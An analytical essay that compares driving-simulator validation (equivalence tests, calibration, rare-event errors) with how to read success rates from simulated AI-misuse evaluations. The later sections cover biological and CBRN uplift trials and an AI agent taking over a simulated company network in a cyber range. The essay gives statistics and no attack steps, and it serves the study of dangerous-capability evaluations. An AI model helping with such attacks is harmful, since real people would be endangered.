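Speeds were higher in the simulator in six of the 16 studies, lower in two, similar in two and mixed in four. Of the remaining two, one got different results from two simulators and the other measured only how much speed varied. Two of the six are weak evidence, because in Harms's study the difference was not significant and in Bella's it appeared only at the two easiest sites. The studies therefore don't support a general rule that people drive faster in simulators than on real roads.

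Two of the four studies that did not show relative validity concerned driving at night: the sleepiness study by Hallvig and colleagues, and a study of speeds through a work zone by McAvoy, Schattler and Datta (2007). Two studies can't show that darkness was the cause, but they are a reason not to assume that a simulator validated for daytime driving is also valid for night driving.

Blana compared five early validation studies with twelve more recent ones and found poor absolute but good relative agreement in both groups. Better computers, better images and more expensive simulators had made little difference. *A systematic review of abnormal behaviour detection and analysis in driving simulators* (2025) nevertheless recommends high-fidelity simulators for research on unsafe driving. These simulators may let researchers record more kinds of behavior, but the reviews by Blana and by Wynne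 and colleagues give little reason to expect that fidelity alone will make the behavior more realistic.

Other recent reviews cover related subjects. *The use of micromobility riding simulators in road safety research* (2025) concludes that bicycle and e-scooter simulators still need better validity. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) deals with tests of automated vehicles, so it has little bearing on whether human drivers behave realistically in simulators.

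### Problems with the verdicts

Knapper and colleagues inferred verdicts from the data for the many papers on their list that did not state one. They took the verdict on Klee and colleagues' study from Mullen's review, so the two counts are not independent. One of the two "partly" verdicts on absolute validity is for Jamson and Jamson (2010), which compared two types of simulator with each other. As with Groeger and Murphy's two simulators, agreement between them can't show that either one resembles real driving.

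Reviewers may disagree about the direction of a result. Blana lists a 1995 report by Reed and Green among the studies in which speed varied more in the simulator. Knapper and colleagues, citing a 1999 article by the same researchers, report that speed varied more on the road. If both publications describe the same experiment, as seems likely, at least one review is wrong or the reviews used different measures.

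The number of simulators with absolute validity also depends on the definition. *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026) defines absolute validity as requiring identical behavior in identical situations, and concludes that this is "obviously not met in any driving simulator". If the definition allows some difference in behavior, the number depends on how much is allowed, and most studies never set a limit.

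### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers usually test whether the simulator and the road differ significantly, and claim validity if they don't, instead of setting a margin of acceptable difference. *Establishing driving simulator validity* (Himmels, Weigl and colleagues, 2024) reports a systematic search in which most studies that claimed validity had reasoned this way. *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues) explains that the inference is wrong both logically and statistically, because a test can fail to find a difference that exists.

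Suppose 20 people drive on the road and 20 others drive the simulator. Speeds in each group have a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 10 × √(2/20), or about 3.2 km/h, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 6.4 km/h either way. If the simulator group averages 5 km/h more, the interval runs from −1.4 to 11.4 km/h. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the simulator's average speed could still be wrong by 11 km/h.

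If the simulator adds 5 km/h, an experiment of this size will fail to detect the error about two times in three. With 100 people in each group, it would fail only about 6 percent of the time. A faulty simulator is therefore much more likely to appear valid in a small experiment than in a large one. The twelve recent studies in Blana's review averaged 20 participants.

Erratic driving in the simulator also makes the test easier to pass. If the standard deviation of simulator speeds were 15 km/h instead of 10, the interval would extend about 8 km/h either way, and a difference of 7 km/h would count as a match. A crude simulator could then look more valid than a good one, which may be one reason Wynne and colleagues found no simple relationship between fidelity and validity.

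A stricter significance level also makes a simulator more likely to pass, because a difference must be larger to count against it. In a drug trial, where researchers hope to find a difference, the same strictness would be cautious. Blana reports that Alicandri and colleagues (1986) treated a difference as significant at p < 0.10, because they thought missing a real fault in their simulator was worse than suspecting a false one. Reed and Green required p ≤ 0.01. In the experiment with 20 people per group, a difference would have to exceed about 5.3 km/h to count against the simulator under Alicandri's rule, and about 8.6 km/h under Reed and Green's.

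Blana had warned about this in 1996 with an example from aviation. In a small experiment, an error of 0.1 radians per second (about 6 degrees per second) in how fast an aircraft pitches up or down may not be statistically significant, although a test pilot would consider it crucial. In a large experiment, an error a hundredth of that size may be statistically significant but irrelevant to flying.

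The usual test is biased toward finding absolute validity, yet few studies found it. The common claim that simulators get levels wrong is therefore fairly secure, at least for speed. The claim that they get rankings right is weaker, because tests of relative validity have the same bias and most simulators passed them.

### Relative validity needs more than a missing interaction

Researchers often test relative validity by checking whether the effect of a condition differs between the simulator and the road (an interaction). If the interaction is not significant, they conclude that the effects are the same.

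Suppose rumble strips slow drivers by 5 km/h on the road and 8 km/h in the simulator, with 20 drivers in each setting and a standard deviation of 6 km/h in individual drivers' speed changes. The confidence interval for the difference between the two effects is 3 km/h plus or minus about 3.8 km/h. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant, so a simulator that exaggerates the effect by 60 percent would pass a validity test that only requires a non-significant difference.

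In the THC trial by Veldstra and colleagues, the smaller dose slowed drivers' reactions to the car ahead by 0.95 seconds on the road and by 0.12 seconds in the simulator, but the interaction was far from significant (p = 0.40). They also looked at the effects in each setting separately, so they rightly did not take the nonsignificant interaction as evidence that the simulator and road results agreed.

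For absolute validity, they also set an upper limit on the effect size of the difference between settings. This is better than relying on the p-value alone, but it doesn't account for the uncertainty of the estimate. A small sample can produce a tiny estimated difference by chance.

### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test asks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. For average speed, researchers would proceed as follows:

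1. Before collecting data, they set a margin, which is the largest error that would not change the decision they want to make. Here it is 3 km/h.
2. They start from the assumption that the simulator is wrong by at least 3 km/h in one direction or the other. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference.
3. They work out how many drivers they need to have a good chance of rejecting that assumption if the simulator is accurate.
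4. They measure the difference *d* between the averages and its standard error *SE*, and calculate (3 + *d*)/*SE* and (3 − *d*)/*SE*. The first tests whether the simulator is too slow by 3 km/h or more, and the second whether it is too fast by that much.
5. If both results exceed the critical value, about 1.65 in a large sample, they conclude that the simulator matches the road to within 3 km/h.

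The last two steps are the same as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −3 and 3 km/h. The interval is 90 percent because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5 percent chance of error.

The table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. The standard deviation is again 10 km/h, and different people drive in each setting.

| Drivers per setting | Simulator minus road (km/h) | 90 percent interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
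|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | −4.3 to 6.3 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 200 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No significant difference | Equivalent |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Significant difference | Equivalent |
| 200 | 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | Significant difference | Not equivalent |

With 20 drivers per setting, the simulator can't pass the equivalence test even if the two measured average speeds are identical, because the confidence interval is wider than the margin. If the true averages are the same, researchers need about 190 drivers per setting for an 80 percent chance of passing. If drivers really average 1 km/h faster in the simulator, researchers need about 310 per setting.

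Having the same people drive in both settings greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If their speeds in the two settings correlated at 0.68, as in Ouimet and colleagues' study of young men, a little over 60 people would be enough. That is feasible, but it is three times the average sample size in Blana's review.

Researchers can test relative validity in the same way by setting a margin for the difference between two effects. To show that the simulated effect of the rumble strips is within 2 km/h of the real one, they would need about 155 drivers per setting, assuming the true effects are equal. If the real effect is 5 km/h, the simulated effect could still be off by up to 40 percent.

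How meaningful the result is depends on the margin, because almost any simulator can pass if researchers choose a wide one. Himmels, Fischer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* that acceptable uncertainty depends on the risk attached to the decision. A margin of 3 km/h might be acceptable for choosing between two road signs but not for setting the speed at which a car brakes automatically. They also point out that aviation has an international manual on which simulators are needed for which uses, while driving research lacks such standards.

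Veldstra and colleagues also use the term "equivalence test" for comparing a drug's effect with alcohol's. Noisier data make their test more likely to classify the drug as being as harmful as alcohol. That may be a sensible precaution, but the same rule would be useless for validating a simulator, because noisier data would make the simulator more likely to pass.

Himmels, Weigl and colleagues and Lakens and colleagues also recommend Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Suppose one hypothesis is that the simulator has no error, and the other is that its error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. If 20 drivers per setting produce a difference of 1 km/h, the Bayes factor is only about 1.8 in favor of no error, which is hardly any evidence. With a standard deviation of 20 km/h, the same data give a factor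 of about 6. An alternative hypothesis that allows implausibly large errors can therefore make a small study look convincing, so researchers have to justify their choice of alternative as carefully as they would a margin.

### Small errors in level and large errors in rare events

A simulator that passes an equivalence test for average speed can still badly misstate how many people drive dangerously fast. Suppose speeds on a road are normally distributed with a mean of 76 km/h and a standard deviation of 8 km/h. In the simulator, the mean is 84 km/h and the standard deviation is the same. The average is about 10 percent too high, but the error in the share of fast drivers is much larger:

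| Speed | Share above it, road | Share above it, simulator | Simulator share divided by road share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 31% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 90 km/h | 4.0% | 23% | 5.7 |
| 100 km/h | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 110 km/h | 0.001% | 0.06% | 54 |

Raising the speed threshold by another 10 km/h roughly triples the error. In a normal distribution, the number of drivers falls off faster and faster with distance from the mean, so shifting the whole distribution toward a high threshold puts many more drivers over it. The simulator's estimate is therefore worse for rarer events, even though its speeds are wrong by the same amount for every driver.

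This affects the choice of margin. A simulator with a mean of 79 km/h is within 3 km/h of the road mean, yet 8.5 percent of its drivers exceed 90 km/h, about twice the share on the road. To keep the overestimate of that share below 50 percent, the simulator's mean could be at most about 1.6 km/h too high. For the share above 100 km/h, the limit is about 1.0 km/h.

The spread of speeds matters too. If the simulator's mean is right but its standard deviation is 10 km/h instead of 8, the share above 100 km/h is 0.8 percent, six times the real figure. According to Blana, average speeds usually differ little between simulators and the road, but speeds vary more in the simulator, as they did at the Florida intersection.

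Lane-keeping has the same problem. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road. Slightly less steady steering could produce a ratio that large. Suppose a truck crosses the line when it is 50 cm off center, and its position is normally distributed around the center with a standard deviation of 20 cm. Raising the standard deviation to about 23 cm would make the truck spend two and a half times as long over the line.

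Real speeds don't follow a normal distribution exactly, especially at the extremes. The fastest drivers may be drunk, late for work or fleeing the police, and an ordinary sample of volunteers includes few such people. The figures in the table therefore illustrate how errors grow but don't provide a formula for correcting them.

### The effect depends on the scale

Relative validity requires an effect of similar size in both settings, but for rates there are several ways to measure size. Suppose using a phone raises the share of drivers who crash in a simulator from 20 to 40 percent, and the real rate without a phone is 2 percent. The real rate with a phone depends on which measure of the effect carries over:

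| What stays the same | Effect in the simulator | Real rate with a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20 percentage points | 22% |
| Ratio | 2 | 4% |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 5.2% |
| Shift along a normal curve | 0.59 standard deviations | 7.1% |

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the simulator, they rise by a factor of 2.67, from 20/80 to 40/60. On the road, multiplying odds of 2/98 by 2.67 gives a rate of about 5 percent. The last row applies if drivers crash when their safety margin runs out and the phone reduces everyone's margin by the same amount.

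Each of the four predictions has relative validity on its own scale, yet the largest is more than five times the smallest. A researcher who reports that a simulator has relative validity for a rate therefore has to name the scale. If the real rate without a phone were also 20 percent, all four predictions would be 40 percent. The choice of scale matters only because the simulator gets the baseline wrong, so researchers who study rates can't set absolute validity aside as easily as those who study average speed.

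The design of the experiment sometimes suggests which scale to use. Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply on every simulated drive but on only one real trip in ten. If drivers respond the same way in both settings, and using a phone doesn't change how often the car ahead brakes, simulated rates of 20 and 40 percent correspond to real rates of 2 and 4 percent. The ratio stays the same, but the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 2. If the baseline is instead too high because people leave shorter safety margins in the simulator, assuming the same shift along a normal curve may be a better guess.

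The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose using a phone raises the crash rate from 20 to 40 percent among novices and from 5 to 15 percent among experienced drivers. The effect is larger for novices in percentage points (20 compared with 10), but larger for experienced drivers as a ratio, because their crash rate triples while the novices' rate doubles. Two researchers could therefore use the same simulator data to draw opposite conclusions about which group most needs a phone ban.

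Some mismatches remain when the scale changes. In the traffic-light experiment by Krause and colleagues, the simulator exaggerated the fall in speeding on all four scales.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

If researchers know how a simulator errs, they may be able to correct its results. The simplest correction, or calibration, is a straight line:

real = *a* + *b* × simulated

If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the simulator has absolute validity. If *b* = 1 but *a* is not 0, the simulator gets every level wrong by the same amount but every difference right, which is strict relative validity. If *b* is between 0 and 1, the simulator ranks conditions correctly but exaggerates the differences, and if *b* is above 1, it understates them. If *b* is negative, the simulator reverses the ranking.

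For example, if real speeds at three points are 40, 50 and 60 km/h and simulated speeds are 54, 74 and 94 km/h, then *a* = 13 and *b* = 0.5, so a simulated reduction of 10 km/h corresponds to a real reduction of 5 km/h. For rates, a straight line can produce impossible results, such as a crash rate below zero, so researchers usually fit the line to the logarithm of the odds.

To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers need the same measure from both settings under several conditions. Two conditions are not enough, because a line fits any two points exactly, so researchers can't check the fit. The conditions should also cover the range in which researchers want to use the line. If the data establish *b* only to within ±0.2, a prediction 30 km/h from the middle of the data is uncertain by ±6 km/h for that reason alone.

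Researchers also have to decide whether to fit the line to conditions or to individual drivers. A simulator can reproduce the effect of a phone call exactly and still rank drivers at random. The slope would then be 1 across conditions but 0 across drivers. Random error in the simulator scores also flattens the line. If half of the variation in those scores is random, the estimated slope will be about half its value under perfect measurement.

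A calibration can fail even when the simulator, the drivers and the type of road stay the same. Knapper and colleagues' figures for driving without an extra task were about 44.8 km/h in the car and 51.6 in the simulator on a city street, and 101.0 and 104.3 on the motorway. The line through these two points has *a* = −10.3 and *b* = 1.07. Applied to the wayfinding tasks on other city streets with the same limit, it gives:

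| Task | Simulator (km/h) | Corrected (km/h) | Instrumented car (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation system | 48.3 | 41.2 | 45.0 |
| Paper map | 49.0 | 42.0 | 47.5 |

In both tasks, the correction makes the error larger. The uncorrected speeds were too high by 3.3 and 1.5 km/h, and the corrected speeds are too low by 3.8 and 5.5 km/h. Perhaps people who have to find their way have less freedom to drive too fast, so most of the error that the line corrects for was absent in these tasks. Two points are also too few for a reliable line, but more data from driving without an extra task would not have shown how the error changes when drivers have to navigate.

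A correction works on a new task only if the cause of the error stays the same. A speedometer that reads 5 percent high in the real car affects most tasks alike, so researchers can correct for it. An error that arises because simulator drivers face no real consequences may be small on a sharp curve, which limits speed anyway, and large on an empty straight road. A new display, a different group of drivers or different simulated traffic can also make an old correction useless.

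Researchers can check this by leaving out one task at a time, fitting the line to the others and predicting the task they left out. The prediction errors are a better guide to how well the line will work for a new task than its fit to the old ones. Researchers can also predict the uncorrected error directly. In Knapper and colleagues' four comparisons, speeds in the simulator were too high by 6.9, 3.3, 3.3 and 1.5 km/h. If a fifth task were drawn at random from the same kind of tasks, the 95 percent prediction interval for its error would run from about 4 km/h too low to 12 km/h too high. Overtaking into oncoming traffic differs from those four ordinary stretches of driving, so even this wide interval could be too narrow for that maneuver.

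## Reading success rates from simulated misuse tasks

Researchers who study AI risk also replace a dangerous task with a safe one. To find out whether an AI system would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, they have people attempt a harmless stand-in, such as producing a virus that causes no disease or writing a plan that nobody will carry out. Sometimes an AI agent, a system that works through a long task by itself, makes the attempt instead. The researchers then report how many attempts succeeded or give each one a score.

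An uplift study compares how well people do such a task with and without help from an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### Trials in the laboratory and on paper

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 percent), as did five without them (6.6 percent).

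The language models seemed more useful on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (p = 0.059). The group with models did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

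Most other trials use written work. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers that had reported a trial with human participants by July 2025. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan.

Anthropic describes a later trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 points where an error would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

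The AI developer Reflection compared its Beam model with the model Kimi K3 in a written planning trial with 20 novices. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. A trial this small doesn't support that conclusion, and comparing two models can't show whether either helps more than the internet alone. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials.

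Amazon's trial is much larger. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. By the researchers' criteria, the model gave material help only with radiological plans. Amazon then changed the model and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

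Researchers can test an AI agent's ability to carry out cyberattacks without a human participant. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Mythos had reached 6 successes in 10 attempts by May. With only ten attempts each time, the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.37).

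### The argument from simulators

Research on driving suggests a way to read these results:

1. Simulators preserve contrasts between conditions better than they preserve levels.
2. Simulated misuse tasks resemble simulators in the relevant ways.
3. We should therefore trust the contrast between groups in a misuse task more than the success rate.

The driving evidence supports only a weaker version of the opening premise. Simulators usually reproduce the direction of an effect, but they often misestimate its size by a factor of two or more, and sometimes they reverse its direction. Most of that evidence concerns average speed, while success in a misuse task is a rate, so it also matters whether an effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio.

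The difference between two groups' success rates may also be less biased than either rate but less precise, because chance affects both groups. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with language models runs from about 2 to 13 percent. The interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and with so few successes they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

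Misuse research also provides evidence that differences between groups change with the setting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer for up to 13 hours. Those with language models did far better than those with only the internet and beat experts on several tests. Gupta and colleagues, in their list of earlier studies, put the gain in accuracy at 4.16 times. The laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task was 1.42 times, and the upper limit of its interval was 2.62.

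The participants, tasks and measures differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the move from computer to laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. But there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in the laboratory. People there can learn by trial and error, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Bad advice also hinders people more when they have to act on it. Joe Torres, a researcher on the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models often gave quick answers that were plausible but wrong.

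A written test includes the part of the project that a language model is best at and leaves out much of the rest. A driving simulator is different because the motion it lacks has no special connection to the rumble strips or road signs that researchers test in it.

### No road to check against

Driving researchers can measure a simulator's error by driving an instrumented car on a real road, but nobody can run the equivalent check for a biological attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that test results are generally hard to link to real-world harm, because real tasks often have vague objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure.

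Records of past plots are the closest equivalent here to data from real driving. Gupta and colleagues used these records to set thresholds for their experts' ratings. The table compares the share of known plots in which the attackers used the weapon with the experts' average estimates of the chance that a model-assisted plan would reach that stage. For nuclear material, the records cover thefts, and success means that nobody recovered the material.

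| Type of plan | Past plots | Technical experts | Security experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear material | 17% | 8% | 14% |

The estimates don't match the records in level or in rank order. Radiological plots have the lowest success rate in the records, but the technical experts rated radiological plans as the most likely to succeed.

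This is weak evidence that the experts were wrong. Past plots had many different aims, while every participant in the trial planned for a set scenario. The radiological figure comes from only 3 of 42 plots, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. The past plotters also didn't have this model, so plans that participants wrote without it would be a fairer comparison. Still, past plots give misuse research something like on-road driving data, and comparing the simulated task with them doesn't support the idea that the task at least ranks things correctly.

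The laboratory trial also provides a partial check on predictions, rather than plans. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of people with only the internet and 27 percent of people with language models would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both rates and the difference between them. If specialists misjudge a laboratory exercise this badly, their estimates of whether a written attack plan would succeed deserve even less confidence.

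Success rates from simulated cyberattacks are easier to check against real ones because companies hire testers to attack their real networks. The AI Security Institute plans to track how AI-assisted tests perform on real systems. Researchers could also run the same agents on a simulated network and on the real network it copies, the design most driving studies use.

### Volunteers and attackers

People in a driving simulator are usually drivers, but the volunteers in an uplift study are not attackers, and researchers know little about how volunteers and attackers differ. Gupta and colleagues gave their participants a profile of an invented attacker to help them take that person's point of view, but a profile can't give them an attacker's determination. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting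 such tests, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance.

Because researchers assign the task, the results mostly measure performance, in Evans's sense. They don't measure how many people would choose to attempt a real attack, or whether access to an AI system would make more people try. If a model doubled the number of attempts without changing the success rate, the expected number of successful attacks would double, but an uplift study would show no effect.

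The results also depend on which attackers the volunteers represent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that AI may give well-resourced groups less relative help because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. For example, a model might triple novices' chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, a gain of 0.2 percentage points, while raising a skilled team's chance from 20 to 26 percent, which is a factor of only 1.3 but a gain of 6 points. A trial with only novices can't show which group the model makes more dangerous.

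Skill in using the models also matters. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with language models never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, though heavier use did not predict success in the cell culture task. Hindustan Times reported that on one virology test, experts scored 22 percent, novices with language models scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent without a human. Novices may get far less from a model than it can offer, and an attacker who spent months learning to use one might get more.

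### Missing stages, detection and failure

Every misuse task leaves out parts of a real attack. Some omissions make success more likely than it would be in reality, and others make it less likely:

| Feature of the task | Example | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers provide the materials and equipment | Hong and colleagues | Raises it |
| Nobody carries out the plan | Gupta and colleagues; Anthropic | Raises it |
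| No defenders, and no penalty for setting off alerts | AI Security Institute | Raises it |
| Safety filters switched off | Hong and colleagues | Raises it, compared with ordinary users |
| Short time limit | Gupta and colleagues; Anthropic | Lowers it |
| No help from other people, and no study between sessions | Hong and colleagues | Lowers it |
| Limit on computing effort | AI Security Institute | Lowers it |

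Some omissions raise the success rate and others lower it, but we can't calculate their net effect because nobody has measured how large most of them are. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on computing effort, but it also says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Detection alone could greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose each of the 32 steps in the simulated attack had a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attacker out. About 19 percent of attacks would avoid detection, and a success rate of 30 percent would fall to about 6 percent. A model with information about the defenders might proceed more carefully, so the real drop could be smaller. The ranking of models could also change, since the model that completes the most steps on an undefended network may also set off the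 most alerts.

Whether a contrast survives depends on what AI does at the missing stages. Suppose 10 percent of people complete a stand-in task without AI and 20 percent complete it with AI, and that a real attack has further stages which 10 percent of people without AI would pass. The chance of success in the whole attack is the product of the two:

| At the missing stages, AI | Pass them with AI | Whole attack, without and with AI | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
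|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference | 10% | 1% and 2% | 1 | 2 |
| Helps there too | 20% | 1% and 4% | 3 | 4 |
| Makes detection more likely | 4% | 1% and 0.8% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The stand-in task shows a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 2. Only the ratio carries over to a real attack, and only if AI makes no difference at the stages the task leaves out. The trial can't test that assumption because it doesn't include those stages. For example, if using a chatbot leaves records that lead the police to the attacker, AI could lower the chance of success.

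When failure has no consequences, a simulated task can also hide the difference between people with and without AI. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts at each task, while a real attacker may get hurt or caught after a failure. Suppose one attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time without AI and 20 percent of the time with it. After 20 attempts with no penalty for failure, 88 percent of people without AI and 99 percent of people with it would have succeeded, so AI would seem to help very little. If each failure had a 10 percent chance of ending the project, the success rates would fall to 52 and 71 percent, and the gap between them would grow from 11 to 19 percentage points.

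Researchers can split a long project into segments and let people attempt later segments even if they failed earlier ones. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends this design because few people complete a whole protocol. It gives more information about where AI helps, but it makes the overall success rate harder to work out. For example, when 40 percent of people pass each of three segments, the share who would pass all three is about 6 percent if the results are independent and 40 percent if the same people pass every time.

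### The choice of comparison group

The contrast between groups also depends on which tools the comparison group can use. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the internet group, though 4 of its 76 members said they had occasionally used them anyway. STREAM points out that search engines increasingly include AI, so a control group may unintentionally get help from it. This would make a model look less useful than it is.

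Researchers also choose different comparisons on purpose. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Reflection compared Beam with a recent model. Suppose 2 percent of people succeed with 2023 tools, 6 percent with an existing model and 7 percent with a new one. The success rate with the new model is 3.5 times the rate with 2023 tools and about 1.2 times the rate with the existing model. The larger ratio measures how much AI has changed what novices can do, and the smaller one measures how much releasing this model would add. Neither is wrong, but a developer who reports only the smaller one could release many models in a row that each seem to add almost nothing.

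Comparing results from separate trials is even riskier. The same system card reports that people who used Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors on average, fewer than those who used its successor, Opus 4.6. This does not establish that the older model gave better help, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. With 10 people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

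### The case for absolute rates

Despite these limits, success rates are the right evidence for some questions. A single success proves that something is possible. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the AI Security Institute's simulated network from start to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that a model can do it, although the confidence interval for the rate runs from about 11 to 60 percent. The institute concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. Anthropic used a similar rule in another written trial, where it would have counted a single plan as notable if graders judged it both credible and substantially improved by the model, provided the results also stood out from those of earlier models.

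A single success proves more when the simulated task includes more of the real one, but it doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Five people completed the core laboratory tasks with only the internet, so the four successes with language models are no evidence of uplift.

Failures in a small trial prove much less than successes, because they can't rule out a success rate that would be alarming if it applied to real attackers. None of the 12 people who used Mythos Preview wrote a protocol that would have worked, but if the true success rate were 20 percent, all 12 would fail about 7 percent of the time.

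Safety decisions also require knowing the absolute level of success, because a model that triples the success rate might raise the expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 100 to 300. Many safety thresholds therefore refer to a level. For example, Anthropic set its threshold for notable performance in the virology protocol trial at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors.

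The average number of errors doesn't determine how many protocols would work. If all 18 points were equally difficult and errors were independent, an average of 1.8 errors would mean that about 15 percent of protocols had none. An average of 4.3 would correspond to about 0.7 percent, and 6.6 to about 0.03 percent. Reducing the average by a third, from 6.6 to 4.3, would then make a working protocol 27 times as likely. But if everyone failed at the same two points, the same reduction would make no difference, because no protocol would work.

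Gupta and colleagues state some of their thresholds directly as success rates, which is clearer, but the result depends heavily on which experts make the estimates. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties on average, and security experts gave them 19.6 percent. The researchers used the lower estimate, which put the plans below the 4 percent threshold, while the higher one would have put them far above it. The threshold is also a rough guess. No biological plot in the records caused 100 casualties, the number the scenarios aimed for, so the researchers used the share that caused at least 10.

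For an overall finding of uplift, their framework requires, in addition to these levels, a significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the rating scale, both when people use the model from the start and when they use it to revise a plan. Combining the two is sensible because the level and the improvement are vulnerable to different errors.

A threshold without absolute validity can also be useful as an alarm. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated virology tasks with a threshold of 0.80. It takes these scores as support for the view that the model may be able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and it applies safeguards on that basis. This decision only requires that models reach the threshold before they become dangerous, not that 81 percent of real attempts would succeed. This is hard to check,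 and Anthropic doubts that differences in scores on a separate DNA design test reflect differences in real-world success.

Anthropic relies largely on experts' judgments for its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably doesn't cross it, but points out that fewer than ten experts may have been involved and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

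### What a rate, a difference and a ratio can support

A success rate on a simulated misuse task supports claims only about that task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2 percent of novices with mid-2025 language models completed the core tasks in an equipped laboratory within eight weeks (confidence interval about 2 to 13 percent). A risk report can cite this result, but it can't conclude that about 5 percent of would-be attackers would succeed. The report should also describe the pass mark, because the success rate depends on it. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task by a factor of five after the trial, before they knew each participant's group. This didn't favor either group, but it may have raised both success rates.

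A difference in success rates supports a claim about how much the AI system changed the result for these people on this task. In the laboratory trial, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, and the interval from about −10 to 7 excludes the 15-point gain that forecasters had predicted. A report may state this result, but it shouldn't present the difference as the number of additional successful attacks per 100 attempts, because the stages missing from the task would usually make the difference smaller.

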